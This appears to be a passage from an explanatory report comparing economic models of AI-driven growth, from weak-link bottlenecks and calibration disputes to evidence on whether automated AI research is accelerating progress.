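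The result depends heavily on these numbers. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Freezing automation would then remove at least a few percent of productivity growth, instead of at least 87 percent. The rate would be half as high if the true share in 2023 were 64 percent instead of 81, and it would be hard to tell those two shares apart with confidence. The estimates have already changed. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk from February, gives a gap of 5 points. Jones and Tonetti mark their numbers as preliminary and plan to repeat the measurement many times, which would show how consistent ChatGPT's answers are but not whether they are right.

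### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which output funds research. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines take over more and more tasks. The weak links remain, with σ at 0.3.

In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

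In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a newer run that Charles Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. These dates are probably too early even on the simulation's own assumptions, because it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual trend.

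Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. If they eventually do everything, production becomes Y = BK and growth explodes. If 5 percent of tasks always need people, making the other 95 percent free multiplies output by 3.6 when workers don't move between tasks. Growth then falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5 percent a year.

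In the slower simulation, however, the paths with and without permanent human tasks are indistinguishable for 75 years. A finance ministry that believed this simulation would not need to know whether a machine can ever comfort a frightened patient as well as a nurse can.

Growth in the slower simulation is also closer to exploding than you would expect from its 2.5 percent rate. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with one number, which works like the loop gain for automated research. Growth explodes if this number is above 1. It is 2.06 in the computer simulation and 0.95 in the historical one. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, growth at 0.95 would eventually settle at 19 percent, though only after a very long time. At 0.90, it would settle at 9 percent. The forecast for the next few decades is therefore much more robust than the forecast for the distant future,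 provided that automation continues at its historical pace.

### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas accept that growth theory allows an explosion. They point out that an ordinary textbook Solow model produces one if capital replaces labour and the parameters take innocent-looking values. They also think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But they argue that growth of 10 percent or more in the next 10 to 15 years would require five assumptions to hold together:

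1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The assumption about spending comes back to the Baumol effect. If automated goods make up half of spending and their output grows by 30 percent a year, they add 15 percentage points to growth. If people shift their spending to live music, personal care and houses in good locations until automated goods make up a tenth of the total, the same 30 percent adds 3 points. This assumption seems the hardest of the five to get around, because such a shift can hold growth back however good the machines become.

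The assumption about cyberattacks looks less important for growth. Attacks would have to do additional damage worth roughly 5 percent of output every year to bring growth down from 15 percent to 10. Jones warns that weak links may bring harms sooner even as they delay benefits, since breaking one link can stop a whole chain. But that is mainly a reason to protect the financial system and other critical links, however fast the economy grows.

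Explosive technology is not strictly necessary either. In the robot example, growth reached 26 percent with no new ideas, though the economy had to invest half of its output. But without faster research, the other assumptions have to hold more completely.

The five assumptions are not independent, since AI that could automate research could presumably automate much else. If each has a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is therefore higher than the 17 percent found by multiplying the probabilities.

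Moll, but not Imas, has bet money on the outcome, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The fast-growth side wins if American real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15 percent above its peak as of a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession does not count. AI systems do not count as members of the population. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total on fast growth. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it, including $40,000 from Moll.

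At these odds, the bet breaks even if the probability of fast growth is 20 percent. Presumably Moll thinks the probability is lower and MacAskill thinks it is higher, but the bet does not show by how much. It also will not settle the wider argument, because if growth peaked at 12 percent, Moll would win even though he and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely.

### The case that bottlenecks are weaker

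Epoch AI's model, described in *GATE* (2025), simulates how much an economy invests in AI and which tasks that investment enables AI to do. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, used the model to test the Baumol effect and found that it limited growth less than they expected. In the model, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent when AI can do between 50 and 70 percent.

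Tasks are complements in this model too, with σ at about 0.6, and the weak-links formula helps explain the result. With σ at 0.6 and workers able to move, making 30 percent of tasks free multiplies output by 2.4, or 20 percent a year if it happens over five years. With σ at 0.3 and workers unable to move, it multiplies output by less than 1.2, or about 3 percent a year. Potlogea and Ho also ran a version in which workers cannot move and investors are unsure how much automation is possible. Growth in that version was still 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

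Potlogea and Ho are frank about the model's failures. Its default growth rate for 2027 is 23 percent, which they call "far too aggressive to be plausible". It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, when the largest announced project was worth $500 billion. Either investors were missing an extraordinary opportunity, or they could see something that the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho suggest that it may omit slow adoption and the difficulty of building robots. They conclude that nobody should be very confident either way, and their results support that conclusion better than they support any particular growth rate.

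Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) responds to an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. Coey thinks their approach is a reasonable way to measure past automation but unlikely to change an optimist's mind, because nothing in it is specific to AI. Coey says it omits five things: research aimed at bottlenecks, AI that improves itself, the possibility that AI changes the parameters of research, digital workers, and tools that help people with a task instead of replacing them.

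Digital workers probably add the least. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already replace people completely at a task, so a digital worker is much the same as a machine that suddenly gets better at that task.

Research aimed at bottlenecks is a more serious omission. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task in the same proportion. But the scarcest tasks command the highest prices, so companies have most to gain by automating those. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models a related process in which machines improve by accumulating data. In that model, even when tasks are complements, automation keeps spreading and outweighs the Baumol effect, because machines improve fast enough at the next task to be automated.

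Tools that help people could also matter. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.5 percent a year as the rate at which people improve by introspection. If AI advice made electricians and nurses better at their work and raised that rate to 1 percent, their rule-of-thumb measure of the feedback's strength would rise from about 1 to about 1.14, enough for growth to explode eventually. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

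The remaining reply, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), accepts weak links but disputes how long they will last. It forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because it expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030. Once no essential task needs human labour, the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering. On this view, history is a poor guide because earlier machines each did one job, while AI systems can apply what they learn on one task to others. The data behind Jones and Tonetti's estimates end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this.

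The argument is strong for office work, where AI has improved quickly across many kinds of task. For physical work it is still mostly a prediction. Bayesian Investor argues that software is no longer the main obstacle and that ordinary hardware engineering will solve the rest, but factories also have to build the robots in very large numbers. Other weak links would then limit output. Bayesian Investor acknowledges that energy would be one, and Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources and the slow pace of organisational and political change.

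Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that they expect people to keep doing for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of their examples matter for growth. A government can find out who is right about rewiring without waiting for GDP figures by asking building firms whether a person still does the job and what they pay for it.

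## Why calibrated models give different forecasts

Growth models of AI include numbers for the share of tasks that AI can do, the cost saving on each task, and how quickly firms adopt AI. Calibration means choosing these numbers so that the model matches data or outside estimates. Two economists can use the same equations and still produce forecasts that differ tenfold because they choose different numbers.

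### One formula, two answers

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu forecast how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made their own forecast the same year, using the same formula. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists the four inputs that the formula multiplies.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
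|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving on each | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 |

No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences all push the forecast in the same direction and multiply to a factor of about ten. If Acemoglu had used Aghion and Bunel's figure for the first input and kept the rest, the forecast would have been 2.0 percent. Changing the second input as well would have raised it to 4.3 percent. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much work AI can do and how much of that work is worth giving to it. Both numbers change as AI improves.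 O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that low forecasts of AI's effect on growth are based only on the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

The formula uses Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1 percent of all spending and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1 percent more with the same resources. For small savings, this holds whatever the elasticity of substitution (σ), so σ does not appear in the formula.

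This makes the formula convenient, but it also rules out explosive growth from the start, so the formula can't be used to judge whether growth might explode. Even if firms used AI for every task and it cost nothing, with labour's share at 57 percent the formula would give a gain of 57 percent in ten years, or 4.6 percent a year. The formula leaves out the extra machines that firms would build and any effect of AI on research, and the approximation is poor when savings are that large. It's still a reasonable way to estimate what a known technology will do over a decade.

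### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) begins with much the same multiplication, then adds capital, research and unemployment. The Anthropic Institute, a research body of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effects, and one of the model's inputs comes from records of how people use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. But the equations and inputs are public, so anyone can check the arithmetic. Eighteen economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

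The model covers the United States until 2030. In it, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers. The model also leaves out improvements in robots, and this is the main reason the projections stop so soon.

All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 measurements. AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by wages, and people used it for 10 percent of the work in those tasks, so AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of all work. The values for 2030 are assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

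| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work in those tasks that uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work that uses AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in cost where AI is used | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
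| **Total factor productivity, above the no-AI path** | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| **GDP, above the no-AI path** | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| **GDP growth over the previous year** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Unemployment rate** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The calibration sets the economy's starting point, but the forecast depends largely on the model's assumptions. Within three and a half years, AI's share of all work roughly triples in the modest scenario and rises more than twentyfold in the extreme one. Growth of 15 percent would be extraordinary, but it is half the usual threshold for explosive growth.

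GDP rises by much more than productivity because automated work needs machines. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. The extra capital adds more to output than the productivity gain does, though higher unemployment offsets some of the increase.

The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much capital the economy can add in a few years. The model assumes that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in the rent that capital earns. This response is half of a published long-run estimate, because economies take decades to adjust fully, but it is more than five years of saving at past rates would provide. Korinek and colleagues justify assuming more capital than past saving would supply by noting that companies can build computing capacity in a year or two and raise the money worldwide.

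Rerunning the extreme scenario with other capital supply schedules changes the results. If capital grows by only 1 percent for every 1 percent increase in rent, GDP is 21 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32 percent, and average wages are 9 percent below it. If the economy can get any amount of capital at an unchanged return, GDP is 43 percent above the no-AI path and average wages are 30 percent above it. Whether AI raises or lowers average wages in this scenario therefore depends on the assumed supply of capital, which has little to do with what AI can do.

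Which assumption matters most depends on the outcome being forecast. In the extreme scenario, if the pay of cognitive workers adjusts at once, their unemployment rate is 2.6 percent, but their wages fall 42 percent below the no-AI path. If their pay adjusts very slowly, their unemployment rate reaches 24 percent. The GDP gain varies only between 29 and 37 percent across this range of adjustment speeds. An official could therefore have a nearly perfect GDP forecast and still badly misjudge the cost of unemployment benefits.

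### Why the scenarios contain no singularity

Research speeds up in this model, but the feedback is weak. Research spending takes the same share of GDP with or without AI, so 1 percent more GDP buys 1 percent more research. In the notation used earlier, λ is 1 and β is 2.86, based on past data on how fast ideas get harder to find. The extra research eventually raises the stock of ideas by 1/2.86, or 0.35 percent, which raises GDP by at most another 0.35 percent. The next round adds about 0.12 percent, and all the rounds together turn the original 1 percent into about 1.5 percent, but this takes decades. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI.

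Physical work also limits growth. Suppose AI did every cognitive task at no cost, everyone moved into the remaining jobs, and capital was available at an unchanged return. The model's equations then give the weak-links result from the previous section, 1/(1 − s)², with s at 62.4 percent. Output would rise about sevenfold, not counting any extra research, and then stop rising.

The model also has no link from better ideas to better AI. Korinek and colleagues choose how capable AI becomes in each scenario, so any self-improvement is already part of the inputs. They acknowledge that this excludes singularities and makes the research effect "likely a lower bound". Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public version of the model, says its extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

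The small contribution from research is therefore not evidence against an intelligence explosion. Korinek and Jones have worked together, although Korinek is also an author of the paper with the six-year singularity and Jones is an author of the one that projects a slow acceleration. The two papers' results differ because their models include different things.

Some of the reviewers' criticisms remain unresolved. According to Anthropic, more than one reviewer thought the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Some saw the extreme scenario as closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understates effects already visible in the data.

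### What Americans expect

The scenarios can also show what people's beliefs about AI would imply for the economy. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults through the polling company Morning Consult. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how widely people would use AI, whether it would work alone, how much time it would save, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation.

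They then ran the model on each person's answers. The median result is close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path in 2030 and growth of 5.3 percent a year. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranges from 3 to 19 percent. These figures come from the 3,259 people who gave usable answers to all five questions. This is fewer than the full sample partly because the survey asked each person about either 2027 or 2030, and the scenarios use only the 2030 answers.

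Respondents did not forecast GDP, so the result is sensitive to how the model converts their answers. Based on answers about eight tasks, the median cognitive worker appears to expect AI to be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. But cognitive workers' median answer about their own jobs was 27 percent of working hours. If 27 percent applied to all cognitive work, AI could affect about 17 percent of the economy's tasks, less than in the modest scenario.

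The survey can help a government judge how voters might react to an AI policy. It is weak evidence about what AI will do, since respondents disagreed about how much time AI saves, even on tasks that suit it. About 30 percent thought it saves none, and 49 percent thought it cuts the time at least in half.

### When investment sets the pace

Economists choose how fast automation spreads in the Anthropic Institute's model, whereas *GATE* calculates the pace from investment decisions. An imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software. Chips and research increase effective computing power, which combines the number of calculations with the efficiency of the algorithms. The planner uses some of this power to train AI systems that can do more tasks and the rest to run digital workers. The digital workers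 raise output, which lets the planner invest more.

To calibrate this loop, Epoch AI had to estimate the computing power needed to train an AI system that could do every task. The default is 10^36.5 calculations, about 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of 2025. The estimate draws on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and the plausible range runs from 10^33 to 10^41. *GATE* puts the current trend at a 100,000-fold increase per decade. If that trend continued, full automation would take about 15 years at the low end of the range, 22 years at the default and 31 years at the high end.

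*GATE* describes a second parameter, the FLOP gap, as the main control on the speed of automation. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the calculations a computer does. The larger the gap, the sooner automation starts and the more slowly it spreads. If the gap is small, AI can't do most tasks until shortly before it can do them all. At the default gap, AI begins to take over substantially more work when training runs are about 70,000 times as large as at the start of 2025.

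On the current trend, a 70,000-fold increase would take nearly a decade. Yet the default simulation has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027. The planner's behaviour probably explains most of the difference. When Epoch AI released the model, it reported that the planner immediately puts 20 percent of world output into AI, about 100 times what companies were spending on computing capacity. The planner can also devote more of the existing chips to training. In a year, the world's chips could do about 200 times as many AI calculations as the largest training run had used, so training runs could become much larger before anyone built another factory. The model makes it expensive to add chips suddenly, but evidently not expensive enough to stop the planner from doing so.

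Real investors do not know in advance how well AI will work, and they cannot capture all the benefits of their research. When Potlogea and Ho added both problems to the model, the share of world output going to AI at the start fell from 24 percent to around 15 percent, still far above actual investment. Strengthening the weak-link effect usually did not prevent a large acceleration. These tests suggest that the willingness to invest and the computing power needed for automation affect the forecast dates more than σ does, though they do not rank every parameter.

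Other simplifications bias the forecasts in opposite directions. *GATE* holds total factor productivity constant outside AI, so automated research cannot improve medicine, materials or farming. This makes its forecast of growth too slow. It also assumes that software alone can do physical tasks, which makes the forecast too fast. *GATE* leaves out wider research partly because including it could lead to hyperbolic growth, and a planner who maximises well-being over time is hard to analyse when future consumption has no limit. The model therefore avoids a singularity by construction, as the Anthropic Institute's scenarios do.

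Across the settings Epoch AI tried before release, automation raised growth to between 2 and 20 times its recent rate of about 3 percent, or roughly 6 to 60 percent a year. Epoch AI says the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not its forecasts. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, called its assumptions about costs controversial but thought it valuable to have "a starting point to argue about". His view seems right. A government should not plan around 23 percent growth in 2027, but it can watch AI investment. As long as that investment stays near 1 percent of world output rather than 20 percent, the early dates in the default simulation do not apply.

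### What accounts for the spread

The table compares these models with two from earlier sections.

| Model | Mechanism | σ between tasks | Speed of automation | Horizon | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Cheaper tasks | Not needed | About 5% of tasks in ten years | 10 years | Productivity growth rises by 0.07 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Cheaper tasks | Not needed | 30% of tasks in ten years | 10 years | Productivity growth rises by 0.68 points a year |
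| Korinek and colleagues | Cheaper tasks and more capital | 0.5 | 4%, 12% or 30% of work by 2030 | To 2030 | GDP growth of 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% |
| Jones and Tonetti | Machines improve faster than people | 0.3 | Historical pace, or that of the computer industry | Several decades | GDP growth of 2.5% by 2075, or nearly 10% by 2040 |
| *GATE* | Investment in computing power | About 0.6 | Depends on investment | Typically 80 years | GDP growth above 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks |
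| Davidson and colleagues | AI improves AI and the wider economy | 1 | All software research and 5% of other tasks at once | Until the singularity | Singularity within six years |

The forecasts differ partly because they report different quantities. The MIT Stone Center calculates that the extreme scenario adds an average of 2.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over six years. In the same scenario, GDP growth peaks at 15.4 percent in the final year. Acemoglu's 0.07 is also an average addition to productivity growth, so the comparable figure is 2.1, which is about 30 times as large. The 15.4 is about 220 times as large, but it measures total GDP growth.

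Most of the remaining difference over the next decade comes from the speed of automation. GDP grows by about 15 percent a year in the extreme scenario when AI does 30 percent of the work, and growth passes 20 percent in *GATE* when AI can do 30 percent of tasks. The comparison is loose, because the first share is of work that AI does in the United States and the second is of tasks that it could do anywhere. Still, the two models differ more on when that much automation will happen than on how it would affect growth. In Aghion and Bunel's estimate, AI also takes on 30 percent of tasks, but this happens over ten years, the saving on each task is smaller, and the extra capital is not counted.

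O'Neill and colleagues attribute the range of forecasts largely to whether the forecaster expects artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. That fits the highest and lowest forecasts in the table but is less helpful for those in between, because growth reaches 15 percent in the extreme scenario even though people still do half of all cognitive work.

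The elasticity of substitution, σ, matters less over this horizon than the weak-links arguments might suggest. With everyone employed, the equations of Korinek and colleagues give an extreme-scenario GDP gain of about 42 percent if σ is 0.3 and about 44 percent if it is 0.6. AI roughly doubles productivity where people use it, which is too small a gain for the other tasks to hold output back much. σ matters much more when tasks become almost free, as in the weak-links table of the previous section.

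Feedback from research matters most in the longer run, when it determines whether growth levels off or keeps accelerating. A government planning for the next four years could reasonably set this question aside if it thought automated research was far off. It could not do so if AI took over most software research next year, because the assumed pace of AI would then be the first part of the Anthropic Institute's model to be wrong.

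The speed of automation is also easier to observe than the other assumptions. The curves that Korinek and colleagues chose for their three scenarios imply that AI will be involved in about 2, 4 or 7 percent of all work at the start of 2028, compared with 1.4 percent in the middle of 2026. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*) that the next year or two would show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are rising. A regular survey of how much work people do with AI, not only how many firms have adopted it, could distinguish the extreme scenario from the modest one well before 2030.

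## Measuring the parameters that decide whether research feedback explodes

Whether automated research speeds itself up depends on three things economists can try to measure: the returns to research (λ/β), how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, and how much of the research AI does. For each of the first two, some reasonable estimates imply that progress accelerates and others imply that it fades. A few companies hold the best data on the third and publish little of it.

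### Returns to research

In Jones's model, the stock of ideas grows steadily at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Economists therefore estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of a field's results by the growth rate of its research effort. If results double every year while effort doubles every two years, the ratio is 2.

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared results with research effort in fields from farming to semiconductors. They found that effort had to keep rising to keep progress steady. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years came to need about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

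This does not rule out an explosion. An 18-fold increase is just over four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over roughly the same four decades, so the ratio is near 5. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives similar ratios for the cost of computing, about 7 historically and 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, but warns that both may be too high. For the American economy as a whole, the value of β that Korinek and colleagues use gives a ratio of only 0.35.

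Forethought also collects estimates for software. Most measure results by how much less computing power a program needs to reach the same performance.

| Kind of software | Estimated returns to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a standard optimisation method | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
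| Algorithms of all kinds | about 4 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI, and the plausible range for that estimate is 0.8 to 2.4. The last row is very rough because it compares efficiency gains of 28 percent a year with growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, most of whom presumably never worked on improving an algorithm.

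From this evidence, Forethought guesses that the returns for AI software are between 1 and 4. This includes up to a doubling for improvements that developers make after the main training run, and perhaps another doubling for new abilities, which efficiency figures mostly leave out. Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power grew throughout the historical period and may have made many of the software improvements possible. Each adjustment is sensible, but any one is large enough to move an estimate across 1.

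Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) uses two measures of research effort for language models. The first, the number of published papers on language processing, gives returns of 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, according to a comparison in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The second is OpenAI's staff and computing power. After late 2022, its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its computing power about 3.7-fold, which Ho and Whitfill's weights combine into a 3.2-fold annual rise in effort. Language models became about three times as efficient each year, so this measure gives returns just under 1.

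Both measures omit some relevant research. The one based on papers on language processing leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models borrowed from image recognition. The one based on OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out academic research that OpenAI drew on. If academic effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, the second measure overstates the growth of effort and so understates the returns.

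Results are even harder to measure than effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list published estimates of how fast AI software improves. Under their assumption that research effort triples each year, these estimates imply the following returns.

| Annual gain in software efficiency | What it covers | Implied returns to research |
|---|---|---|
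| 1.5-fold | Main training run, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Main training run, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Main training run | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All software improvements | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All software improvements | 2.1 |

The difference in efficiency gains between small and large models matters a great deal for a software explosion. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained older designs with and without certain innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the model. The remaining gain is 2.6-fold over eleven years, or about 9 percent a year. If software could improve only that fast without more computing power, the returns to research would be about 0.1.

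Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation for the same finding. Researchers may have discovered methods that suit ever larger models because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed number of chips, they would have had a reason to look for other kinds of methods. This is plausible, but nobody can check it against the historical record, because computing power never stopped growing.

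Even perfect data on steady growth would reveal only the ratio of λ to β, not the difference between them, which determines how sharply progress accelerates. A sudden jump in research effort would be more informative because it would immediately change the growth rate by an amount that depends on λ but not β. AI may soon cause such a jump, but by then a government would have less time to act on what it learned.

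### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

If AI supplies millions of extra researchers while the number of chips stays the same, waiting to run experiments on those chips could slow every researcher down.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of AI companies' research spending goes on computing power. If computing power and researchers combine in Cobb-Douglas form, the effective returns to research with a fixed number of chips are then only a third as high. This lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and brings all of Ho and Whitfill's other estimates below 1 too.

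Forethought points out that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, computing power for research effectively doubles along with the number of AI researchers, and the discount disappears. However, this happens only if experiments on small models are informative enough. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, they may use up every gain in efficiency by making the experiments bigger. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which suggests that small experiments can be informative.

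Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had earlier tried to measure the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and researchers. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, at most 25 company-years. Headcounts came from a business database and chip prices from rental rates. Pay came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

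Computing became much cheaper over this period, while researchers' pay changed little. If computing and researchers were complements, companies should have spent a rising share of their budgets on researchers, who were becoming the bottleneck. They did not, and the first regression gives a σ of 2.58. If that estimate is right, the two are good substitutes, and adding many AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

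Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies responded by spending a larger share on computing, as they would if experiments and researchers were complements. In this second regression, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but zero is within the estimate's margin of error. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

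They prefer the second version because, if the first were correct, the size of the largest models should not have affected its result. But the second version has a serious weakness. Companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always the same multiple of the amount used for training. That assumption nearly fixes the number of large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair. Still, the answer depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones, and researchers can test that.

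Progress could still be fast with σ below 1. In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, σ is about 0.83 and unlimited AI labour makes software progress about 30 times faster. At that limit, six months would bring as much progress as 15 years did before. In the earlier example of bottlenecks, where σ was 0.5, the limit was a factor of 2.

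### How much of the research AI does

The explosion condition also depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, which companies' headline numbers measure poorly. At Google DeepMind, AI made 91.3 percent of code changes as of September 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site. But only 11.9 percent of requests to add code to the company's systems went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. DeepMind could therefore put AI's share of this work at about nine tenths or one eighth, depending on whether it counts work that needed more human instruction.

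Other measures have similar problems. Cunningham and colleagues report that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but progress is unlikely to have risen as much. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power that runs coding models grew 100-fold in six months, but outsiders don't know how small the share was at the start. When surveyed directly about productivity, technical workers estimated that AI tools made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic staff estimated about 4 times, but people may well overestimate how much a tool helps them.

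Anthropic has come closest to measuring the share of research tasks that AI has automated, which is the share used in the models. Tadepalli describes a catalogue that divides Anthropic's research and development into 378 task categories, weights each by the staff time it takes, and rates how far AI has automated it. Anthropic publishes only the totals, so outsiders cannot see which tasks remain for people and would therefore hold research back.

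Another approach is to give AI research problems to solve by itself. Cunningham and colleagues report mixed results from AI companies' own tests. Models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 did better 50 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. These results are good evidence that AI is becoming more useful in research, but weaker evidence that it could do the research alone, because benchmark questions differ from the problems that arise in training a real model.

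The most direct measure is whether AI progress itself is faster. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

A large contribution from AI does not by itself mean that research is accelerating, because in Jones's model even steady progress requires ever more research effort, and AI could be supplying much of that extra effort. The head of a company also has reasons to sound optimistic.

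The evidence of acceleration is stronger at Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to the summary of METR's findings in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, and faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

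METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors. METR also said that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Outside readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than on its data.

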